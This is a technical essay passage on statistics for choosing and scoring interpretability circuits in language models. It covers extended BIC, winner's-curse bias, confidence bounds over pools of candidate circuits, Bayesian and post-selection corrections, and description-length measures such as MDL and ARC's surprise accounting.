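Suppose an analyst runs a network 1,000 times on varied prompts. In each run, the analyst tosses a coin for each of 32,000 edges to decide whether to keep or ablate it, then records the output. The analyst then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which edges were intact, with one coefficient per edge. If none of these edges affects the output, every true coefficient is zero, and any edge given a nonzero coefficient is a mistake.

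A thousand runs are too few to fit 32,000 coefficients together, so the analyst tests the edges one at a time. A useless edge exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, so about 5,000 useless edges pass. BIC's penalty is log 1,000, or 6.9, and about 0.86% of useless edges exceed it. That is about 275 edges, four times as many as ACDC kept for the Greater-Than task. With 100,000 runs, BIC's count would fall only to about 22, and AIC's would stay at about 5,000.

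The problem is worse when the analyst searches over whole sets of edges. A regression with as many coefficients as runs fits the data perfectly, even if the data are pure noise. If the analyst also estimates the noise variance, −2ℓ̂ falls without limit as the fit becomes perfect, so the criterion selects the perfect fit however large the finite penalty per edge. For this reason, *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (Gohain and Jansson, 2022) considers only models with far fewer variables than observations.

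BIC fails here because it treats all candidates as equally probable beforehand. This is harmless when the candidates are three models, but when they are all the subsets of 32,000 edges, it amounts to giving each edge a probability of one half of being in the model. The expected size of the model is then 16,000 edges, with a standard deviation of 89. An analyst who uses BIC has in effect assumed, before seeing any data, that the model almost certainly has between 15,700 and 16,300 edges, and 275 is small by comparison.

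BIC's penalty of log n doesn't correct for the number of candidates, because it is calculated for each model separately. Scott and Berger (2010) point out in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* that the relative evidence for two models stays the same however many other variables are considered. Only the models' prior probabilities can account for the number of candidate variables.

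They show the effect in a simulation with ten real variables, to which they added 1, 10, 40 and then 90 useless ones. When the prior made all subsets equally probable, the analysis accepted 0, 2, 5 and 10 of the useless variables. With a prior that adjusts for the number of variables, it accepted 0, 1, 0 and 0.

### Extended BIC and its relatives

Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed such an adjustment for BIC in 2008. Write p for the number of available edges, k for the number in the model and C(p, k) for the number of different sets of k edges. Then

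extended BIC = −2ℓ̂ + k log n + 2γ log C(p, k),

where the analyst chooses γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 this is ordinary BIC. At γ = 1 it corresponds to a prior that gives every model size the same total probability and divides it equally among the models of that size. There are 32,000 models with one edge, so each gets 1/32,000 of the share for its size, while the empty model has the share for size zero to itself.

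At γ = 1, the threshold for adding a first edge therefore rises by 2 log 32,000, from 6.9 to about 27.6. A useless edge exceeds it with probability of about 1.5 in ten million, so the expected number of false edges among the 32,000 candidates falls from 275 to about 0.005, or about one in every 200 searches.

The threshold is lower for later edges. The penalty for a 68th edge is 2 log(31,933/68), or 12.3, which makes the total threshold 19.2. This is reasonable, since finding 67 edges with real effects is evidence that such edges are not so rare. In Scott and Berger's smaller example with 30 variables, the prior odds are 30 to 1 against adding a first variable but only 2.1 to 1 against adding a tenth. With 60 variables, the odds are 60 to 1 and about 4 to 1. *Bayesian Model Choice and Information Criteria in Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (Foygel and Drton, 2011) uses a simpler form, with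 a penalty of 2γ log p for every edge. The two forms are nearly the same for very small models, but for 68 edges the total penalty is 1,411 under the simpler form and 967 under the original.

Chen and Chen proved that extended BIC is consistent if γ is large enough. Wu and Wang (2019) give the condition in *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression*. If p grows no faster than n^κ, then γ must exceed 1 − 1/(2κ). With 32,000 edges and 1,000 runs, κ is log 32,000 / log 1,000, or 1.5, so γ must be more than about 0.67. (The theorem describes what happens as n and p grow together, so a value of κ from a single dataset is only a guide.)

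With the simpler penalty, the condition means that the total penalty for an edge, log n + 2γ log p, must exceed 2 log p. The luckiest of p useless edges lowers −2ℓ̂ by roughly 2 log p, so the penalty must be larger than the improvement that edge is likely to produce. Ordinary BIC meets this requirement only when n is greater than p², which for 32,000 edges means about a billion runs. Barber and Drton (2014), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection with Bayesian information criteria*, prove a version for finite samples of yes-or-no outcomes, with essentially the same threshold.

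The risk inflation criterion, which Dean Foster and Edward George introduced in 1994, sets a penalty of 2 log p per variable. In the example, the penalty is 20.7 and the expected number of false edges is 0.17. One version of the high-dimensional BIC that Wu and Wang describe uses a penalty of log log n times log p, or 20.0 in the example. Its consistency proof allows p to grow exponentially with n. Mendes and Pinto (2023), in *Generalized Information Criteria for Structured Sparse Models*, list several other corrections, including a revised risk inflation criterion. All of them adjust the penalty for the size of the pool in some way.

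A stricter threshold also excludes real edges. Suppose every edge's on-off variable and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 runs, an edge needs a coefficient of about 0.08 to have a 50% chance of passing BIC, and about 0.17 to have the same chance with extended BIC at γ = 1. In Scott and Berger's simulation, one real variable had a coefficient of 0.41, and its probability of belonging to the model fell from 96% to 22% as the number of useless variables rose from 1 to 90. Without the adjustment, that probability stayed above 90%.

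The consistency proofs also require conditions that a network may not meet. Foygel and Drton assume that the true model is small, that no small group of variables is nearly redundant, and that every real effect is well above √(log(np)/n), which is 0.13 here. The coin tosses make the edges' on-off states independent, which prevents redundancy among the variables, but the edges' effects can still interact. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are missing, so the effects of these heads don't add up as a linear regression requires.

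Gohain and Jansson also point out that extended BIC is not consistent if n stays fixed while the noise shrinks towards zero, and they propose a variant that is consistent. This could matter for networks, whose outputs have no measurement error. An analyst would be close to this case if a linear model described a network almost perfectly on a fixed set of prompts.

### Circuits with fixed weights

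Most circuits have no fitted coefficients, so the penalty of log n per edge has no basis for them. The penalty for the size of the pool still applies because it comes from the prior over candidates. An analyst could therefore drop the k log n term from extended BIC and keep the rest. At γ = 1, the remaining penalty for a 68-edge circuit would be 967 points, which is equivalent to a KL divergence of 0.48 per prompt over 1,000 prompts.

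This criterion needs a limit on circuit size. Only one set contains all 32,000 edges, so C(p, p) is 1 and the full network receives no penalty. Since it reproduces its own output perfectly, the criterion would always select it. Scott and Berger describe the same feature of the prior in regressions, where the penalty for extra variables becomes an advantage once a model contains more than half of the candidate variables. The simplest remedy is to exclude circuits with more than, say, 1,000 edges.

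Even with that limit, the criterion can only help to choose between circuit sizes. AIC, BIC and extended BIC give all 68-edge circuits the same penalty, so the one with the best measured fit is still selected. The penalty also doesn't correct the score that the researchers then report for that circuit.

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 circuits of equal size, each with a true score of 0.80, and reports the highest average score. Each circuit is tested on its own set of 100 prompts, and its scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3, so each average has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of 1,000 independent normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the analyst will report a score of about 0.90, which is about 0.10 too high.

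The bias grows slowly with the size of the pool. It would be about 0.05 for ten circuits and 0.15 for a million. It shrinks faster as the number of prompts increases. Using 10,000 prompts per circuit would reduce it from 0.10 to 0.01.

Real candidates are not equally good, and this reduces the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly propose changes to a language-model system and keep the one that scores best. Leaving out errors that all the candidates share, its formula for the winner's bias is

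(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal values, and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences. When the candidates are equally good, h² is zero. If the true scores in the example also had a standard deviation of 0.03, h² would be one half. The winner's score would be about 0.07 too high, but the winner would also be better than the average circuit by 0.07. With a standard deviation of 0.09, the bias would be 0.03 and the real advantage 0.28.

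Luck therefore matters most when candidates are nearly equal. This often happens towards the end of a search, when the remaining candidates differ by an edge or two.

An inclusion threshold creates bias even without a large pool. An edge whose true effect is one standard error below the threshold still passes about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that when such an edge passes, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. Researchers who report each edge's effect on the same prompts they used to select it will therefore tend to overstate the weakest effects.

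### A bound that allows for the whole pool

A program can choose from far more circuits than the 1,000 in the example. Naming one edge out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so naming 68 in order takes 1,018. The order doesn't matter, which saves 320 bits and leaves about 700. In natural logarithms, which the formulas here use, log C(32,000, 68) is 483.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, converts this number into a guarantee. Suppose that a circuit's score on each prompt lies between 0 and 1 and that the n prompts are independent. The probability that the measured average exceeds the true one by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). If there are M circuits, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Setting that product to 5% gives

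t = √((log M + log 20) / 2n).

With 95% confidence, no circuit in the pool has a measured score more than t above its true score. This bound applies to the selected circuit however the search found it, provided that the search could only return circuits in that pool. The table gives t for four pools.

| Pool | log M | Margin at n = 1,000 | Margin at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit fixed in advance | 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
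| Any 26 of 144 heads | 66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Any 68 of 32,000 edges | 483 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Any set of edges | 22,181 | 3.3 | 0.33 |

With 1,000 prompts, a 68-edge circuit that scores 0.95 might have a true score as low as 0.46. To reduce the margin of error to 0.04, the analyst would need about 160,000 prompts, compared with only 1,000 if the circuit had been fixed in advance.

Dividing the network more coarsely helps, as the row for 26 heads shows. Mendes and Pinto find something similar for regressions. When variables enter in groups, the penalty depends on the number and size of the groups and is smaller than the penalty for choosing the same variables one by one.

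The pool may also contain circuits of different sizes. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) proves a version of the bound for sets of logical rules, in which the length of each rule set's description replaces log M, so rule sets with shorter descriptions get a smaller margin. The analyst has to choose the encoding for the descriptions before looking at the data.

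The bound requires a score with fixed limits, but KL divergence has no upper limit and the rescaled faithfulness score can exceed 1. One suitable score is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the network rank the same token first. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) instead uses log loss and keeps it bounded by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all tokens.

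They apply the bound to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal signal as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They ran calibration text through GPT-2 Small and collected the features that the text activated, which were 24,510 of the 24,576 in the dictionary. The logarithm of the number of possible sets of that size is 454, close to the figure for 68 edges.

They then replaced the network's signal with the autoencoder's version and derived an upper limit on the original network's loss. With 2,000 new text sequences, the limit was 9.2 bits per token if it had to hold only for the set they had collected, and 14.0 if it had to hold for every set of that size. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, so the stricter limit lost most of the useful information. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that they didn't need the stricter limit, because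 the calibration text was separate from the test text.

Independence is the condition that circuit studies are most likely to break. In the earlier example, 1,500 sentences from 15 templates counted as about 138 independent ones. With 138 sentences, the margin for one fixed circuit would be about 0.10. For 68 edges, it would be more than 1, so the bound would exclude nothing.

The bound also covers only chance error in the score, but the score itself may favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), some candidates scored higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism even though they reproduced the original model's behaviour less well. The same misranking occurred among circuits returned by ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, and it was about equally common with KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. A larger pool gives the search more chances to find a circuit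 that benefits from such an error.

### Why the real bias may be smaller

A margin of 0.49 is a worst case, and the usual bias is probably well below it, partly because the candidates overlap. Two circuits that share 67 of their 68 edges will get nearly the same score on any set of prompts, so the second adds almost no chance of a high score by luck, although the bound counts it as a full extra candidate.

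Correlation between scores also reduces the bias in the earlier example. If the analyst tests all 1,000 circuits on the same 100 prompts and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the expected bias falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Researchers could estimate the correlation in their own search by scoring pairs of candidates on the same prompts. Scores will be highly correlated for near-duplicates at the end of a search, but may not be for circuits from different parts of the network.

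Greedy search is another reason. ACDC makes one decision per edge, so a run visits at most about 32,000 circuits and is unlikely to find the luckiest of the e^483 circuits with 68 edges.

ACDC would have visited different circuits with other prompts, so the bound has to cover every circuit the search could have returned. Using 32,000 in the formula to claim a margin of 0.08 is therefore wrong. The true bias of a greedy search probably lies between the two figures, but neither calculation determines where.

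The smaller figure is valid if the path is determined using separate data. Suppose an analyst ranks the edges by EAP on one set of prompts, then uses 1,000 new prompts to decide how many of the top edges to keep. The analyst is choosing among at most 32,000 circuits, all fixed before the new prompts were seen, so the margin is 0.08. If the analyst considers only 20 sizes, the margin is 0.05.

Unreported attempts have the opposite effect, because the formula counts only the circuits the program could return. Twenty abandoned tasks, metrics or ablation methods would add log 20, or 3.0, to log M. The margin for the 68-edge pool would still round to 0.49, while the margin for a circuit that the researchers present as fixed in advance would rise from 0.04 to 0.05.

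That calculation assumes that someone kept a list of the attempts. An analyst who glances at a plot and drops an idea leaves no record of it, and nobody can say how many other ideas they would have tried if the results had been different. Changing the prompts between attempts also changes the claim being tested. If a circuit fails on one set of templates and the researchers switch to easier templates, the final score may be accurate for the easier set but provide little evidence about the behaviour they set out to explain.

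### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians would object that these corrections are unnecessary. In their view, a posterior distribution describes what to believe given the data, and the data are the same whether the analyst looked at one circuit or a thousand. The results that other prompts might have produced are irrelevant.

In the normal example, suppose that the candidates' true scores and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 0.03. The best estimate for any circuit is then halfway between its measured score and the average score of all the circuits. The highest-scoring of 1,000 circuits measures about 0.14 above average, so its estimate is 0.07 above average, which is its expected true advantage. This removes the selection bias without using the number of candidates.

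Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe when this holds for online experiments, in which a company tests changes to a product and launches the ones that do well. The posterior needs no correction for selection if each experiment tests a different change and the prior correctly describes how the true effects vary. It does need correction if the company tests one change many times and keeps only the favourable results.

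A search over many different circuits resembles the first situation. The second would arise if researchers scored one circuit on ten sets of prompts and reported the best score.

The reply is sound if the prior is sound, but that condition is hard to meet for circuits. Under a flat prior over subsets, the expected share of edges in the model is one half. Scott and Berger show that no fixed probability per edge can adjust for the number of candidate edges. The analyst must either lower the probability as that number grows or learn it from the data. The number of candidates therefore still affects the analysis through the prior, and extended BIC is one way to include it.

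Learning the prior from the data has its own risks. A common shortcut is to find the single most likely value for the prior probability that a variable matters, then treat that value as known. Scott and Berger found that this can give absurd results. If the empty model fits best, even by a little, the estimated probability is zero and every variable is ruled out, while if the full model fits best, the estimate is one and every variable is included with certainty.

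Mudd and colleagues reduce the dependence on the prior by letting the amount of correction vary between experiments. They tested their method on 167 real experiments that the company had repeated. Measured against the repeated results, the average error was 0.00128 for the uncorrected estimates, 0.00112 for a standard Bayesian correction and 0.00101 for their method. The uncorrected 90% intervals contained the right value 92% of the time, so by that measure selection had done little harm in these experiments. Just as the company could check its prior against repeated experiments, circuit researchers could check theirs by rescoring a random sample of candidates on new prompts.

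### Intervals for a winner

Analysts who don't want to rely on a prior can use post-selection inference, which calculates confidence intervals that account for the selection. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two guarantees. A marginal guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, so if many laboratories each searched for a circuit and reported an interval for the one they found, 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. A conditional guarantee applies to the particular winner, so the interval would be right in 95% of the searches that this same circuit won.

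Researchers who want to make claims about a specific circuit need the conditional guarantee. A marginal guarantee can hold on average even if the intervals are usually wrong for some of the selected circuits.

The polyhedral method is an established way to get conditional intervals. Given that the winner's score was higher than the runner-up's, the score follows a normal distribution with its lower part cut off, and the interval contains the true values compatible with the observed score. If the winner only just beat the runner-up, the data provide little information about its true score, and the interval can be extremely wide or even infinite. Such narrow wins are likely to be common in circuit searches, where many candidates differ by a single edge.

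Bakshi and colleagues avoid the problem by adding randomness to the selection. Their method usually picks the candidate with the best score but sometimes picks a slightly worse one, with probabilities that the analyst knows exactly. Because the choice depends less on the scores, more of the information in the winner's score remains for estimating its true value. In their simulation, their intervals and the polyhedral ones both achieved the intended conditional coverage, but the polyhedral ones were about six times as long.

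Their method applies when the score of a set is the sum of its members' scores and those scores are approximately normal. EAP's plain top-k list nearly meets these conditions, since it ranks edges by their average effect, so the method could give an interval for the effect of each selected edge. It wouldn't give an interval for the faithfulness of the whole circuit, which isn't a sum over edges, and it doesn't cover a sequential search like ACDC's.

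A correction can also make an estimate too imprecise for the decision it is meant to inform. *Valuing Winners* (2026) examines experiments in which a company must decide whether to replace its current option with the best new one. Removing the bias can increase the variance so much that the company cannot tell whether the change is worthwhile. The circuit equivalent would be a valid interval that is too wide to show whether the winner is better than an earlier circuit.

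Data splitting is simpler. The analyst searches on one part of the data and calculates an ordinary interval on the rest. This interval is valid for any search method and any score, but the search has less data. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulation, splitting the sample in half gave valid intervals of reasonable length but noticeably worse winners.

This disadvantage is serious in a clinical trial, where each patient is expensive, but much less so when a template can generate any number of prompts. An analyst who has searched on 1,000 prompts can generate 1,000 more and get the margin of 0.04 for a single circuit, without counting the pool or choosing a prior. This takes more work if the claim covers many phrasings, because someone must also write new templates.

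## Description length as a penalty on explanations

Extended BIC adds a penalty for the size of the pool of candidate models, which BIC lacks. Minimum description length (MDL) includes that penalty from the start. It counts the bits needed to state an explanation and then correct its errors, and favours the explanation with the smallest total. Researchers have applied MDL mainly to features and weights, but the same reasoning works for circuits.

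### Two-part codes

Imagine that a sender has run a network on a set of prompts and wants to tell a receiver what the network did. The receiver already has the prompts, and the two have agreed on a code. The sender transmits an explanation E, followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct its errors and recover the network's behaviour D. This message is a two-part code, and its length in bits is

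L(E) + L(D | E).

Code lengths correspond to probabilities. The best code for an outcome of probability P uses about −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Conversely, an explanation that takes L bits to state has, in effect, a prior probability of 2^(−L). If the receiver can always tell where a message ends, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so no code can give short descriptions to many explanations.

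In the regression on 32,000 edges with 1,000 runs, the analyst can estimate a coefficient only to within about 1/√n, and stating it to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n, or 5 bits. BIC's penalty is the same quantity in different units, but it leaves out the bits needed to tell the receiver which edge the coefficient belongs to. Naming one edge out of 32,000 takes 15 bits, which brings the total to 20. Extended BIC's threshold of 27.6 for a first edge is also 20 bits when converted.

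A circuit with fixed weights has no coefficients to send, so L(E) only covers the names of its edges, which take about 700 bits for 68 edges. Correcting its errors takes a number of bits per prompt equal to the KL divergence divided by log 2. With a divergence of 0.02, the corrections take 29 bits for 1,000 prompts and 2,900 bits for 100,000. The number of prompts therefore affects the choice of circuit, as it does with BIC.

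Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, avoid this by treating error and description length separately. They argue that researchers have exact access to the network, unlike scientists who must infer a model from noisy data. Researchers can therefore set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it.

### The code is a choice

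Two reasonable codes can rank the same circuits in opposite orders. Suppose that circuit A has 20 edges, which join 40 different attention heads scattered across GPT-2 Small. Circuit B has all 135 edges between ten heads in different layers. (A head has three separate inputs, so each of the 45 pairs of heads has three possible edges.) Both circuits reproduce the network's output equally well. Ignoring the few bits needed to state how many edges or heads there are, the descriptions have these lengths:

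| Code | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| List the edges | 238 bits | 1,255 bits |
| Name the heads, then use one bit for each possible edge between them | about 2,300 bits | 184 bits |

The first code suits an analyst who expects a mechanism to be a few unrelated edges, and the second suits one who expects a small group of closely connected heads. The circuits' fit is the same under both codes, so it cannot be used to decide which code is better.

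One proposal for a neutral measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for every description. But that constant may be larger than the differences in complexity between circuits, and no general procedure can find the shortest program.

An analyst can also keep both codes and use one extra bit to indicate which one follows. Circuit A then takes 239 bits and circuit B takes 185. The analyst no longer has to pick one code, but still has to decide which codes to include.

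### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the principle to probes. A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because a powerful probe may learn to predict a property that is hard to extract from the network's signals. Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to a receiver who already has the signals. A thousand evenly split yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits if the signals don't help, and fewer if a probe can use the signals to predict the labels.

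One suitable code sends the labels in batches. Sender and receiver each train the same probe on the earlier batches and use its predictions to shorten the next one. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early batches poorly and lengthens the code, so the total code length reflects how many examples the probe needs as well as its final accuracy. This penalises complexity without a parameter count, which was ambiguous for alignment maps. Voita and Titov report that their results were more informative and stable than those of standard probes. A short code shows that a property is easy to read from the signals, though the network may not use it.

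Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually train these to represent each token with as few active features as possible. Taken to the extreme, this favours an enormous dictionary with a separate feature for every input. Description length also counts the bits needed to say which features are active. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

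L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

For an autoencoder on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the network's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For the sparse extreme, with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. The larger figure seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way, but it captures only 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact, so Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair.

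These figures exclude the dictionary, which the receiver needs only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per token in a large dataset. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 features would take about 154 million bits. The autoencoder would save that many bits after about 39,000 tokens, compared with sending the network's activations directly. On any realistic dataset, a dictionary with a feature for every possible sequence would take more bits to send than it saved.

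Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and compared those with the same error on test images. Very sparse autoencoders with large dictionaries learned features that resembled whole digits, while dense ones with small dictionaries learned fragments. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes.

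They also considered when to split features. Suppose that two on-off features each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can contain just these two, or it can add a third for tokens that have both and use the original two only for tokens that have just one. Splitting always reduces the average number of active features, but it doesn't always shorten the description. If the two features are independent, coding each dictionary feature separately takes 0.938 bits per token without the split and 0.954 with it. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, splitting reduces the total from 0.938 bits to 0.859.

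This result depends on the code. The two dictionaries carry the same information, so a code that exploited the relations between features would need the same number of bits for both. Ayonrinde and colleagues code features separately because people need to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. That requirement is sensible, but it comes from the reader's needs and not from the network.

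### Descriptions of weights and computations

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) decomposes a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders decompose its activations. The method treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. Training pushes the components towards three properties based on MDL: they should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

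The method finds the components needed for an input by estimating each one's effect with gradients and keeping those with the largest effects. It then trains these components to reproduce the network's output without the others. In three toy networks with known mechanisms, it recovered the mechanisms with only small errors.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They point out that a description can be short for every input and still be worthless. An analyst could invent a separate component for each input that produces the right output, and declare all the others unused. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. A complete two-part code would penalise this because the dictionary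 grows with every new input.

Bushnaq and colleagues exclude the lookup table differently, by requiring that removing any combination of the unused components, wholly or partly, leave the output nearly unchanged. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations that do the most damage. The final decomposition meets the requirement only in part. The KL divergence was 0.83 after about 20 steps of adversarial search but 40.2 after 320, so components that the short description omits can still change the output drastically. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because an adversary could exploit small, random interference that rarely matters in practice.

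A mechanism may span several weight matrices, so they also group components by description length. The cost of a grouping is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of times that group i is active, and rᵢ is the number of components in it. The first term is the cost of pointing to a group in a dictionary, and the second is the cost of writing out its contents for someone who has no dictionary. The one-time cost of the dictionary is again missing.

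The result depends on α, which the analyst chooses. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, merging two equally common components shortens the description if one is active more than 13% of the time that the other is. At α = 10, the threshold is 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses.

They look for a short description of the weights that matter for an input, but they ultimately want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. Describing the weights is only a proxy for this, because a few weights could interact in complicated ways. They know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

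The compositional description length proposed by Gauderis and colleagues also accounts for the person who reads the explanation. It is the sum of two parts. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the components and the wiring between them. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate those components to concepts a person understands. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation.

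Breaking a network into simpler parts shortens the total description only if it saves at least as much in representation as it adds in interpretation. A program can measure the representation length, but the interpretation length depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues therefore suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that compression never makes the total longer if the code ranks structures by how easily people understand them. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Finding such a code is the hard part, and the paper, which is theoretical, leaves that problem open.

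### Surprise accounting

The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) scores explanations with a similar sum. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines total surprise as the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise of the outcome given the explanation. The first part counts how many things had to be true of the network for the explanation to apply. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. Such an explanation does not have to be a proof, and it can treat any part of the network as random until someone points out a pattern.

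ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
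| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss and takes one bit to encode. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so knowing that the final gate is OR reduces this to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits per output.

The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In the first layer, one position in each pair has a NOT gate and the other doesn't. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. This makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to 78.1%. The pattern takes 15 bits to state, so the total falls by less than a tenth of a bit.

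The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this makes one half the exact negation of the other. Since either a statement or its negation is true, the circuit always outputs TRUE. An analyst who required every step to save at least one bit would have rejected the NOT pattern and might have missed the full explanation.

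ARC notes that the total is very similar to BIC. When a reader asked in the comments how surprise accounting differed from MDL, the author replied that the two share an idea but address different problems. MDL and BIC select a model for a dataset. If the dataset is the circuit's 256 outputs, the shortest model ignores the input and always outputs TRUE, which predicts perfectly but explains nothing about the gates. Surprise accounting is instead meant to explain why this particular circuit behaves as it does. Similarly, "Choose the name that occurs only once" is a short description of GPT-2 Small's behaviour on IOI sentences, but it doesn't mention any of the heads.

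Another reader asked why the OR gate took only one bit, and pointed out that the explanation must also identify which gate is the OR. With 15 gates, that would take about four more bits. The author replied that the figure depended on a somewhat arbitrary reference class, the set of circuits from which this one is assumed to be drawn. In ARC's class, each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and each input to a gate is equally likely to be negated or left unchanged. With four equally likely kinds of gate, the full explanation would take 31 bits instead of 23.

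It would still be by far the shortest in this example, but the weights of a language model have no obvious reference class. The author said ARC was preparing a paper on the subject and that the core issue remained unresolved.

A language model also has too many possible inputs to check, but the author agreed with a reader that researchers could sample them instead. For example, they might observe that a fault did not occur on a million random inputs, find the explanation of that result with the lowest total surprise, and use that explanation to work out how likely the fault is.

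### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and cite the philosopher Richard Swinburne's argument that simplicity can be evidence for a theory. They also connect compression with understanding, since a good explanation uses regularities in observations to describe them more briefly.

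Another of the three virtues is being hard to vary. By their definition, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase its log-likelihood minus its complexity. If complexity is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, this means that no small change would shorten the two-part code. Several rival explanations could pass this test, because it compares each one only with its close neighbours.

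Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that people measure simplicity in different ways. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. The number of active features in a sparse autoencoder is a measure of parsimony and always favours splitting features, while description length sometimes doesn't. Parsimony also counts a complicated entity the same as a simple one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure for interpretability an open question.

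Even with an agreed measure of description length, the mechanism a network learns need not be the one with the shortest description, because training reduces loss. For example, a code that lists heads would favour the IOI circuit without its backup heads, even though those heads are part of the mechanism.

Another argument for short descriptions doesn't assume that networks are simple. At most 2^k explanations can have descriptions of exactly k bits. Because there are so few short descriptions, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck.

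### When a short description protects against a search

The earlier bound for a pool of circuits allowed each circuit the same probability of error. The analyst can instead allow a circuit with a description of L bits a probability of 5% × 2^(−L). These probabilities add up to at most 5%, because the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. Under the same conditions as before, the margin becomes

t = √((L log 2 + log 20) / 2n).

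With 1,000 prompts, circuit B from the earlier example has a margin of 0.26 if the analyst has chosen the code that names heads, and 0.66 if they have chosen the code that lists edges. The guarantee holds regardless of how the analyst found the circuit.

The penalty fails if the analyst chooses the code after seeing the winner. Someone who already knows that B has won could write a code that describes B in one bit, and the formula would then give a margin of 0.04, the same as for a circuit chosen before any search. An analyst who is unsure which code to use can write several in advance and include the choice in the description. Choosing from a list of 1,000 codes takes 10 bits and leaves B's margin at 0.26.

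The description also has to include everything the search could adjust. The sparse autoencoder figures leave out the dictionary, which contains most of the fitted numbers. The dictionary may add a negligible number of bits per token, but the bound has to include all 154 million bits needed to describe it. A margin of 0.1 would then require about 5 billion independent observations. The figure of 1,405 bits per token therefore offers no protection against over-fitting, and researchers have to check the autoencoder on new data.

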